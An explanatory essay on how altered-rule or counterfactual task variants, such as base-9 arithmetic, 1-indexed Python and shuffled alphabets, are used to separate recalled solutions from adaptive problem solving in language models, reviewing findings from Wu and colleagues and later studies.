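# Counterfactual task variants and altered rules as tests that separate recall from adaptive problem solving

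## Why can a high score not show how a problem was solved?

An altered-rule test takes a task that an AI system already performs well, changes one or more of the task's rules, and measures how well the system still performs. Researchers build such tests because a system can reach a correct answer either by reproducing a solution from its training or by working one out from the problem, and an ordinary test score counts both as successes. This problem is greatest with large language models, which learn to predict text from collections so large that they may well contain a test question or a close variant of it.

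### The blocked path

In a grid world, an agent moves one cell at a time across a simulated board of square cells. Some cells are walls and one is the goal. The agent sets off along the shortest route, meets a wall, goes round it and reaches the goal. It may have planned the detour by noting where the wall stood and searching the open cells for another route, or it may have met so many blocked corridors in training that it only needed to repeat a sequence of moves that had worked before.

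Planning and recall of remembered detours can both explain how an agent gets past a wall. Suppose that a planning agent gets past 98 of every 100 walls, and that an agent with a large stock of remembered detours also gets past 98. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees a success should multiply the prior odds between the two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities of that success under each. That ratio is 0.98/0.98, or 1, so the odds do not change. Testing ten thousand more blocked grids of the same kind would make the 98% figure more precise but would not favour either explanation. An obstacle for which the explanations predict different results could separate them. For example, an agent trained only on walls could be given a one-way gate. No remembered detour fits the gate, but a planner with a description of it can still compute a route.

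A remembering agent of this sort is easy to build. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) describes one that stores the last action it took at each location it visited yesterday and repeats those actions today. If the barriers and food stay put and no noise disturbs the agent's movements, the stored actions will lead it to the food, though perhaps by a longer route than necessary. A new barrier can make a stored action illegal, and the agent then has to switch to another strategy.

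*MemTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry memories of earlier episodes, deliberately adds such a barrier. The agents had four demonstrations per task to draw on, and success fell in every configuration when the route became blocked. With two of the memory types, agents that tried to enter a blocked cell recovered and finished the task only about 30% of the time. Success also fell in the benchmark's comparison baseline, so a blocked route is probably harder in itself, and outdated memories cannot account for the whole loss.

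### The same score from different mechanisms

The best-studied version of the blocked path uses the streets of Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides. No pair of origin and destination appeared in both the training and the test data. On unseen pairs, the model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest path 97% of the time.

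The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. Without detours, 99% of the model's routes were valid. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, to 8% with a 10% chance, and to zero with a 50% chance. A second model, trained on random walks through the same streets, had the same 99% score without detours, but 97% of its routes were still valid when half of its turns were overridden.

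A model that fails under detours can still have a proper map inside it. Vafa and colleagues concluded, in effect, that all their models lacked one, partly because the street map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes was full of impossible streets. But when Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that model's internal activity in *World Modeling in Transformers*, they could read 99.6% of the intersections from it with at least 90% accuracy. They could also edit the model's internal record of where the taxi was. For nearly every intersection they could test, they found a ride in which the model's next move then fitted the false position, which showed that the model used its map.

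The random-walk model nonetheless made an illegal move on about a quarter of the rides in the harshest detour test. Beckmann and colleagues traced these errors to interference between thousands of intersections that share a small part of the model's internal space. On long rides, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, the model recovered much of its performance. In their words, "a model's behavior underdetermines the mechanisms that produced it", and this holds for failures as well as successes. Their explanation covers only the random-walk model, which was the more robust of the two, and may not apply to the one whose performance collapsed at a 10% chance of a detour.

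Both kinds of mechanism occur in practice. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained small language models on grid environments. The model that learned to predict random exploration developed a map-like representation of the grid, while the models that learned to produce optimal routes relied on a procedure tied to the sequence of directions.

### Three grades of recall

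Recall means reaching an answer through something already stored that fits the usual case, and it takes three forms. The narrowest is a stored answer, where the agent has seen this grid before and repeats the moves that solved it. A stored solution template is more flexible. The agent has never seen this grid, but it has seen thousands with a wall across a corridor, so it reuses the familiar pattern of stepping aside, passing and stepping back, with new coordinates. The broadest form is a procedure that works only under the usual rules. It may find a route through any arrangement of walls, but it relies on the agent being able to enter an open cell from any side, so it fails at the one-way gate.

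Adaptive problem solving means working out a solution that fits the task's actual rules and obstacles, including ones absent from training. It is hard to distinguish from the outside from a procedure that works only under the usual rules, because that procedure also performs real computation on new inputs.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish memorization, comprehension and reasoning. They define memorization as near-exact reproduction of a text seen before, comprehension as the use of learned associations that survive a paraphrase, and reasoning as a search whose steps and stopping point depend on the problem. In their example, a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain style may need to reason to answer a fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may need only something like muscle memory to answer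 the next one. The question and the correct answer can be identical for both models, and only their training history differs.

However, their top category, reasoning, includes more than adaptive problem solving. A long-addition routine that always carries at ten would seem to count as reasoning under their definition, because it takes as many steps as the numbers require and then stops. Yet the same routine gives wrong sums in base 9.

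Recall and adaptive problem solving are the ends of a continuum. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, the study that did most to establish altered-rule tests for language models, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) say that their title does not pose a dichotomy. They compared performance under default rules, the ones a task usually has in training data, with performance under altered rules. Scores fell consistently when the rules changed. But for most tasks, the models that did better under the default rules also did better under the altered ones, which suggests that part of the skill carried over.

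Recall and reasoning can also mix within a single answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, examined the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. For a given token (a word or piece of a word), they took the model's 20 likeliest candidates and checked whether it favored those that appeared more often with the same earlier words in its training text. In one case the model had to count how often the name of a fruit appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item, as a person might, but gave a wrong total of 5. That number was strongly associated with how common the phrase "appearing 5" was in the training text. Across the tasks, the leading influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens was how often they followed the words just before them in the training text. A correlation with frequency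 does not prove copying, since a common continuation is often also the right one, but it suggests that a model can use stock phrases for some steps of a worked solution.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model grids in which a locked door blocked the way and a key opened it. The model solved every one. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distractor, though the behaviour would also fit a habit of collecting keys. Neither distraction nor habit could have been identified from the success rate alone.

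### New items and new rules

The usual safeguard against recall is to test on fresh questions. How well this works depends on the training corpus, the text and other data a model learned from. Outsiders can search the corpus for the test if the developer publishes it, but not if the corpus is closed, meaning unpublished. Li and colleagues knew of only two families of language models, OLMo and Pythia, whose main training data were fully open and indexed for search. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested had closed corpora.

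A test can also be fresh because its inputs are new or because its rules are new. Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output under a set of background conditions *w*, written *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*). On the grid, *x* is the layout of a particular board and *w* is the set of rules for how walls and moves work. Drawing another maze changes *x* and keeps *w*, while adding the one-way gate changes *w*. A system that generalises almost perfectly across inputs may hardly generalise at all across rules.

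New questions that follow the old rules guard well against stored answers but poorly against stored templates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show why with an experiment on Olmo 3, a model whose training corpus is open. They split a benchmark in half, trained the model further on "semantic duplicates" of one half, and tested it on both halves. Semantic duplicates share the underlying logic of a test question but differ in wording and setting. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on the half that the training had covered and on the half that it had not. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. Further training on texts that resembled the test questions but were not duplicates brought almost no gain.

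The added training contained no copy or paraphrase of any question in the unseen half, but the model still did better on those questions because it had trained on similar ones from the same benchmark. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real corpora, the score on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. The evidence that the gains did not extend beyond the benchmark is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the comparison test for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, and a test that hard may not detect a real improvement.

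If a model was trained on much of the web, even a question written this morning may closely resemble thousands in its training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) starts from the observation that models sometimes answer a mathematics problem correctly even when researchers remove all of the written reasoning. The model may have remembered the answer or computed it internally. Editing the question so that its meaning and correct answer change can help distinguish the two, because a model that relies on memory should tend to repeat the old answer, while one that computes should adjust its answer. But such an edit can't reveal whether the model relies on a procedure tied to the usual rules, since that procedure will work equally well on the new numbers. The tester has to change a rule to detect this.

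### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

Researchers often call the result of such a change a counterfactual variant. But in philosophy and the study of causation, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on that kind of reasoning with 220 questions, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Many answers are defensible, so a grading model scores whether each answer keeps to the premise and whether its causal steps hold together. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.62 out of 100.

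The corresponding question about the grid is whether the agent would have arrived sooner if the wall had been one cell to the left. This question changes a single fact and keeps the grid's rules. An altered-rule variant changes the rules and then sets an ordinary problem under them, usually with one answer, or a definite set of answers, that a program can check. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between their tests and earlier work on hypothetical events. A model might write persuasive alternative history and still fail to find its way past a one-way gate, so a score on one kind of test is weak evidence of ability on the other.

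### Stated and undisclosed rules

The tester must also decide whether to tell the system about the changed rule. Wu and colleagues state it in the prompt, so the model only has to apply it. Other tests leave the rule for the system to discover. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small turn-based games, the player receives no instructions or objective and has to infer from its own moves how each game works and what counts as winning. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places a model in simulated rooms with movable objects. One room follows ordinary physics, and each of the others has one law changed. *SciGame* (2026) presents real and altered scientific relations through the same interface, so an agent that trusts its prior knowledge over the evidence will get the altered ones wrong.

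An undisclosed rule demands more of the system than a stated one. An agent that walks into an unmarked one-way gate has to notice that something unusual happened, work out what it was, and then plan around it. Failure at any of these steps produces the same low score. When the rule is stated, the tester can ask a simple question about the gate to check whether the system understood the rule before judging its route.

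## How is an altered-rule test built, and what does it measure?

### One task in two worlds

Wu and colleagues call the background conditions *w* in *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*) a world. In arithmetic, the default world uses base 10, and a counterfactual world might use base 9. The general method of addition is the same in both, working column by column from the right with carries, but many sums have a different answer.

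One part of the prompt gives the task and the input, and the other describes the world, for instance by specifying the base. The model's answer, which Wu and colleagues write as *h*(*f*, *w*, *x*), is roughly the most probable reply under the model given both parts. The tester marks the answers from each world against the correct answers for that world. The default-variant gap is the accuracy under the default rule minus the accuracy under the altered rule. A model with a general method of addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, so its gap should be close to zero, while a model whose routine works only in base 10 should have a large gap.

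This reasoning holds only if the task is about equally hard in both worlds. Suppose a model has a general method of addition but makes a mistake in one column out of fifty. It will get about 96% of two-column sums right and about 89% of six-column sums. Converting the numbers from base 10 to base 2 would produce this kind of gap. In a base-2 test by Li and colleagues, for example, 32 + 42 − 35 becomes 100000 + 101010 − 100011, so each number has six digits instead of two. Wu and colleagues used two-digit numbers in every base and chose bases fairly close to 10, apart from 16. They attribute a gap to overfitting, meaning the model has adapted too closely to the default conditions, only where the difficulty is similar.

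The altered rule does not have to be new to the model. Base 9 is an old idea in mathematics, and Wu and colleagues do not try to guarantee that it was absent from training. They compare a very common condition with less common ones. They argue that a learner with a general concept of addition should be able to apply it in any base, much as physicists can use mathematics to work out what would happen in a different universe. This is their reply to the possible objection that the result is trivial because any learner does best at what it has practised most.

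### A worked sum

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with 27 + 62 in the published version of their study. In base 10, the ones column is 7 + 2 = 9, with no carry, and the tens column is 2 + 6 = 8, so the answer is 89.

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8. The right-hand column again adds up to nine, but nine is now one full group with nothing left over, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also adds up to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1 again. The answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

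A wrong answer can show how the solver went wrong, which an accuracy score doesn't record. A model that replies 89 probably added in base 10, because 89 is the base-10 answer and contains a digit that base 9 doesn't have. A model that replies 80 probably worked in base 9, writing 0 for nine, but forgot to carry the 1. The answer 81 suggests that the model converted both numbers to base 10, added them correctly and forgot to convert the result back.

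Many sums, such as 21 + 32 = 53, have the same answer in base 10 and the altered base, so they can't show which base a model used. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only sums whose answers differ between the two. As a result, every sum in their base-8 and base-9 sets involves a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. This makes the altered sets slightly harder, but carrying alone can't explain a large gap between GPT-4's scores in the two bases, because it got all 1,000 of its base-10 sums right when it answered without written reasoning.

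### The comprehension check

A model might also fail because it didn't understand the instruction about the base. To test for this, Wu and colleagues pair each altered task with a comprehension check, a much simpler question that depends on the same rule. For number bases, the model has to say which number comes next. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, and the number after 20 is 21. Half of the 200 checks in each base use numbers that end in the highest digit, so the model has to carry. The other half use numbers that end in 0, to catch models that carry when they shouldn't.

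A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still get the second half right, so it would score 50% in base 9. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so neither score suggests that the model understood base 9. GPT-3.5 scored 77% and GPT-4 scored 90%. Of the four, only GPT-4 understood base 9 well enough for its addition errors to be much evidence about its ability to add.

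The other checks work in the same way. In the chess task, where the knights and bishops have swapped places, the model has to say where these pieces start. In the drawing task, where pictures should come out upside down, the model has to include a line at the top, which should end up at the bottom. In the word-order task, the model turns short sentences such as "anna john saw" back into normal English. Since "anna saw john" and "john saw anna" are equally plausible, the model can't find the answer by picking the more natural sentence.

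Wu and colleagues admit that they designed these checks by intuition. Some of the checks also require part of the skill under test. The check for altered Python, for instance, asks the model to run a very short piece of code, so a model that is poor at running code may fail it despite understanding the rule. A model may also pass a check by knowing where the knights start in the altered game, then lose track of the change three moves later.

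The three scores together allow the following readings.

| Default score | Altered-rule score | Check score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The skill extends to this variant, or the model has practised the variant, or it converts the problem to the default and back |
| High | Low | High | The model understood the rule but could not work under it; if difficulty is equal, its skill depends on the default |
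| High | Low | Low | The model may not have taken in the rule, so the gap says little about the skill itself |
| High | High | Low | The check is faulty or harder than intended, or the test items do not depend on the changed rule |
| Low | Low | High | The model lacks the skill even under the usual rule, so there is nothing to lose |
| Low | Low | Low | The model may lack the skill, or the prompt or the marking may be at fault |
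| Low | High | High | The variant is easier than the supposed default or more common in training |
| Low | High | Low | The high score probably comes from guessing or from an error in the marking |

### What Wu and colleagues found in 2023

The study covered eleven tasks: adding numbers, running code, writing code, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, drawing logical conclusions, placing objects in a room, drawing pictures with code, playing chords, recalling notes from melodies, judging chess openings and playing the card game SET. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM-2. Wu and colleagues ran most tasks with and without an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 was generally the strongest model. The table gives some of its scores, in percent, when it was told to think step by step.

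| Task and altered rule | Default | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running Python code, with positions counted from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Placing objects in a room, with compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
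| Finding the subject and verb, in five other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0 to 70.0 | 95.0 to 100.0 |

The Python task uses ThonPy, an invented language that differs from Python by numbering positions in a sequence from 1 instead of 0. Position 4 of "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. If a program sorts the list "ab", "ba" by the letter at position 1, Python uses the second letter and puts "ba" first, while ThonPy uses the first letter and leaves the list as it is. Wu and colleagues scored the models on 113 test cases whose output differs between the two languages. GPT-3.5's score fell from 54.0% in Python to 10.6% in ThonPy. On simple questions that check whether a model understands the numbering rule, it scored 94.1% for Python but only 25.9% for ThonPy, so its low score on the main task may largely reflect a failure to adopt the new rule at all. Wu and colleagues regard such a drop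 on the comprehension check as itself a sign of overfitting.

GPT-4 also had trouble writing ThonPy: on the 53 programming problems where the change matters, its first attempt was correct 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. When it had ten attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 93.3% of the problems in Python and 64.9% in ThonPy. The smaller gap suggests that GPT-4 could often write a correct ThonPy program, but not reliably.

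In the chess task, half of the 400 openings were legal only from the standard starting position and the other half only from the altered one. GPT-4 judged 87.8% of openings correctly in standard chess, so giving the same answers in the altered game should have scored about 12%. It scored 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 seems to have stopped applying the standard rules consistently without reliably applying the new ones. The other three models scored between 48.5% and 60.2% in standard chess under the same prompt, too close to guessing for a drop in the altered game to show much.

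Errors in the room task look more like the model applying the default rule. The prompt gives new coordinates for north, south, east and west, and the model has to place three objects accordingly. With the compass turned by 180 degrees, GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The task with the small gap asks for the main verb and its subject in sentences such as "had just opened its doors japan to the world". GPT-4 scored only 6 to 10 points lower in the altered word orders, and with 100 sentences per order, a difference of this size in any one order could be due to chance. The gap was small partly because step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 worse at ordinary English. When it answered directly, it scored 88% in normal word order and 63% to 68% in the altered orders. Claude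 did slightly better in every altered order than in normal English. Wu and colleagues describe the fall under altered rules as consistent, which is true of most of the study but not of this task.

### Common variants, longer sums and worked examples

A model's score on an altered-rule test can depend on how often people use the altered rule, so it may not measure general skill alone. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while bases 9 and 11 are rare. Answering directly, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Familiarity can explain this pattern, but distance from the default base can't, because the rare bases are the ones closest to 10.

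The same effect appears in other tasks. In the room task, GPT-4 scored 71% when the prompt swapped north and south, and 23% when it swapped east and west. Some graphics programs draw their vertical axis upwards and others downwards, so the model's training data probably included both conventions. Of the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop-D, which guitarists often use. With the other tunings, its scores tended to fall as the strings moved further from standard tuning, so similarity to the default can matter too.

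Wu and colleagues also tested longer sums. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2% on two-digit numbers to 87.1% on three-digit numbers and 83.4% on four-digit numbers. In base 9, it fell from 38.6% to 32.2% and then 14.6%. They interpret the slower decline in base 10 as an effect of memorization, since a stored answer is no harder to retrieve when the sum is longer.

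A simple model of errors casts some doubt on this. If a solver makes independent mistakes at a fixed rate per column, its accuracy on four-digit sums should be roughly the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. This predicts 14.9% for base 9, almost exactly the observed figure, and 96.4% for base 10, well above the observed 83.4%. Relative to these predictions, GPT-4 did worse in base 10 than in base 9. It could have produced the same difference in percentage points by using a single method in both bases, but less reliably in base 9. The base-10 scores would fit GPT-4 recalling answers to short sums and calculating longer ones, but the figures don't establish that either.

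In another experiment, the prompt included worked examples before the question, each showing a sum done column by column with the carries written out. GPT-4's accuracy changed as follows.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
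| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 8, a single example nearly closed the gap. In bases 11 and 16, one example widened it, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits. Sixteen examples cut the base-9 gap from about 60 points to 11.5, and the gains were levelling off by then. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, but the recovery shows that GPT-4 could carry out most of the altered procedure once the prompt included examples. The original prompt gave the base and its digits but not the procedure, so part of the original gap probably reflected failure to find the right method, and only the rest reflected failure to follow it.

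### When the gap is too large or too small

Wu and colleagues give reasons why their results might understate general ability. Base 11 has one more digit to keep track of than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. A variant may also require a skill unrelated to the one being tested, a problem that has been most prominent in tests with rearranged alphabets.

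The difficulty of a variant can depend on how the model solves it. In one task, the model has to name a particular note of a well-known song, such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", in an unusual key. A model that stores the tune as a pattern of intervals can find the note equally easily in any key. One that stores it in C major has to recall the note and then transpose it, as musicians often do. This extra step makes the variant harder, but a model that needs it has arguably tied the tune to one key, which is the kind of dependence the test is meant to detect.

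Making the variant easier than the original avoids the problem of added difficulty. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) does this by rewriting well-known math and logic puzzles so that their solutions become trivial. Models that excelled at the original puzzles, including models trained to reason at length, tended to fail on the trivial versions. They failed even when they could solve differently worded problems that required the same logic. Neither greater difficulty nor a lack of the relevant skill explains this well. However, a model might have taken the odd wording for a mistake and deliberately answered the famous puzzle. A comprehension check would help rule that out.

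Other problems can make the gap too small. The altered condition may itself have been common in training, as base 8 probably was, and nobody outside the developer can tell how common if the training data is closed. A model may also be able to translate the altered problem back to the default. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues rewrote true premises as false ones, such as "all corgis are reptiles". A model could replace the odd word with the usual one, solve a problem it might already know, and swap the words back. Wu and colleagues suspect this helped keep scores high on that task, where GPT-4 fell only from 98.8% to 82.7%. To prevent a similar shortcut in the drawing task, they told the models not to use the built-in commands for rotating an image.

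They considered base arithmetic and ThonPy safer from this shortcut. Subtracting 1 from every position turns much ThonPy code into ordinary Python, but it fails for dictionaries, which look up entries by label and work the same way in both languages. Base arithmetic is easier to translate into base 10 than their discussion suggests. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes sample answers to 66 + 50 in base 7 that use two different methods. One converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the result to 146 in base 7. The other works directly in base 7, where 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four left over.

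Translation is a legitimate way to solve the problem, and a model that does it correctly has understood the altered rule. But because the model still adds in base 10, its success shows only that it can apply a base-10 routine in a new setting, not whether it has a method of addition that doesn't depend on the base. A tester can check for such a method by forbidding conversion, as the prompt in *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) does for seven-digit sums in base 7. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, typically failed at these sums and often made procedural errors. Training it on a single example improved its performance on sums it had not seen, which fits with how much GPT-4 had gained from a few worked examples. A ban on conversion is hard to enforce, however, because a model may convert without writing it down.

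### Has the gap closed in later models?

The models of 2023 had little room to work through a problem before answering. They were prompted to reason by one added sentence, and Wu and colleagues had to leave PaLM-2 out of the code-running task because its 1,024-token limit cut off most answers. The researchers suspected that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they were short of time, but could manage with enough time to think and revise. Reasoning models come closer to having that time because they are trained to write long intermediate work before they answer.

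Later studies still find gaps in these models, although none of those described here repeats all eleven tasks. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design for arithmetic. It tested eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-OSS-120B. Each had 32 attempts at every problem and up to 10,240 tokens per attempt, ten times PaLM-2's limit.

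Their main arithmetic result is that models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once in 32 attempts. This affects how to interpret any gap between default and variant scores. Suppose a model has a 38.6% chance of getting each base-9 sum right, independently on every attempt. It will almost certainly solve every sum at least once in 32 tries. If another model always solves the same 38.6% of the sums and always fails the rest, more attempts won't help. Both models have the same expected score on one attempt, but the first has a workable method that it uses unreliably, while the second lacks one for most of the problems.

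*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reused the arithmetic questions from the 2023 study to test newer models, including GPT-5, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5. It split the task into stages, including naming the relevant variables, identifying what has changed and working out the result. GPT-5 scored 88.2 out of 100 at naming the variable that the question would change in arithmetic, and 69.3 in a task that involved running code. These scores are closer to a measure of comprehension than of accuracy. They don't show whether the gap in addition has closed, because a model can add correctly in base 9 without being able to label the parts of the problem.

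Working out what a program will do after a stated change seems to have become much easier for models. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at this, but they solved fewer than half of the problems in which they first had to infer a hidden value from the program's earlier output. Success on these tasks doesn't guarantee success on ThonPy, which changes how the language itself works rather than particular values within a program.

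*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested six models on evaluating chess positions and equivalent versions of the same positions. All six failed when the researchers rotated the board. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to expect the usual written form of a position, which lists Black's home rows first. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote out reasoning before it answered, so the study can't show whether reasoning helps. The researchers note that this would require comparing the same model with and without reasoning.

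The largest recent gaps between accuracy on ordinary and altered problems come from small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning, the method that produces most reasoning models, on problems whose stated rules contradict known facts. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on an ordinary set and 41.2% on the contrary-to-fact set, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. The researchers concluded that the models were reciting what they knew, and the models' written reasoning supported this. The conclusion still depends on whether the two sets were equally hard.

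In GPT-5.4-Mini, a newer model, the gap between the original and altered versions grows with the length of the task. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), models answer questions from a database whose contents sometimes contradict common knowledge. The test changes facts rather than rules, but the comparison works the same way. GPT-5.4-Mini answered every simple lookup question correctly in both versions. These questions serve as a comprehension check, showing that the model could read the altered entries. On questions that required it to combine tables, its accuracy fell from 94.94% with the original data to 84.81% with the altered data. On the hardest questions, which required a longer chain of steps, it fell from 77.03% to 58.11%.

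## What happens when the notation or programming language changes?

Base 9 and ThonPy each change only one convention of a familiar notation. Researchers have also made larger changes, such as renaming the actions in planning puzzles, shuffling the alphabet, or asking for ordinary programs in languages that hardly anyone uses. Language models did worse with a shuffled alphabet and far worse in the rare programming languages. In both cases, some models scored much higher when they could run code, which raises the question of what the earlier failures measured.

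### A shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string of letters change into another and applies the same change to a new string. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. In 2023, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 solved many text analogies, including this kind, about as well as people. They concluded that a capacity for analogy had emerged in the models.

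Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that similar problems might be on the internet. They wrote new problems based on a shuffled alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n j r q a".

Suppose "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", and the solver must change "t n j r" in the same way. The last letter has moved one place along the shuffled alphabet, where w follows k. The letter after r there is q, so the answer is "t n j q". A solver that used the ordinary alphabet would write "t n j s". In harder problems the letter moves two places, so "x y l k" becomes "x y l b" and "t n j r" becomes "t n j a".

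GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on Hodel and West's problems, which combined a shuffled alphabet with two-place steps. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, who tested people as well as models, found a similar drop in the models' performance. Both pairs of researchers argued that the models had succeeded on ordinary analogies only because those problems resembled the models' training data.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defended their original finding with a new experiment. They gave six problems with one-place steps to each of 99 people, and six with two-place steps to each of another 97. GPT-4 answered 300 problems of each kind and did clearly worse than the people. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code answered 60 of each kind and did about as well as the people. The prompt did not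 mention code, and GPT-4 used it only to find the positions of letters in the shuffled alphabet.

Some wrong answers also follow a rule that fits the example. The change from "x y l k" to "x y l w" could mean "replace the last letter with w", which would give "t n j w". Webb and colleagues found a valid alternative rule behind 46% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

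### Counting as an auxiliary demand

Webb and colleagues attribute the original failures to counting. They argue that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting the items in a list. The ordinary alphabet doesn't require this counting, because a language model has seen m follow l many times. If they are right, counting is an auxiliary demand, a skill that a variant requires but that the test is not meant to measure. Psychologists who test young children or animals also try to account for such demands, since a child who cannot follow the instructions may fail a puzzle that she could otherwise solve.

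The shuffled alphabet may not require counting either. When the step is one place, the solver can find r in the printed alphabet and read off the next letter. A comprehension check like those of Wu and colleagues would help test this. If GPT-4 could say which letter follows r and still failed the analogies, counting would not be the main obstacle.

The new experiment also changed more than access to code. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only its answer. With code, it usually reasoned at length before answering, and Webb and colleagues asked again whenever it declined to answer. Written reasoning may therefore explain part of the improvement, and a third condition, with reasoning but no code, would have shown how much. The match with human performance is also approximate, because a score based on 60 problems has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points.

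One of the six problem types hardly tests the new alphabet. The solver has to remove a repeated letter, as in changing "x y y l k" to "x y l k", which doesn't require knowing the order of the letters.

The reply weakens the claim that GPT-4 could not solve these analogies because it had only learned to imitate familiar ones. Code supplied the positions, but GPT-4 still had to work out what had changed and apply the same change to the new string. However, the positions made the problem much more familiar. Written as positions, "x y l k" becoming "x y l w" is 1 2 3 4 becoming 1 2 3 5, and "t n j r" is 9 10 11 12. GPT-4 had in effect translated the problem back to default conditions, much as a model does when it converts a base-9 sum to base 10.

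GPT-4 with code is also a different system from the one that Hodel and West tested. Its score is relevant to somebody deciding whether to use GPT-4 with code, but it does not settle whether GPT-4's own skill at analogy depends on a familiar sequence. To find out, a tester would have to remove the need to count without introducing numbers, perhaps with a prompt that lists which letter comes after each letter.

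### Ordinary programs in rare languages

Switching to another programming language is a larger change of notation, and a computer can check the result by running the program. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested six models in Brainfuck and Befunge. Both are esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles, jokes or experiments and seldom use for practical work. The tasks were trivial in Python, but the models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. The early reasoning model o1 did by far the best in Brainfuck. It correctly copied a five-character string 95% of the time but correctly sorted five items only 1% of the time.

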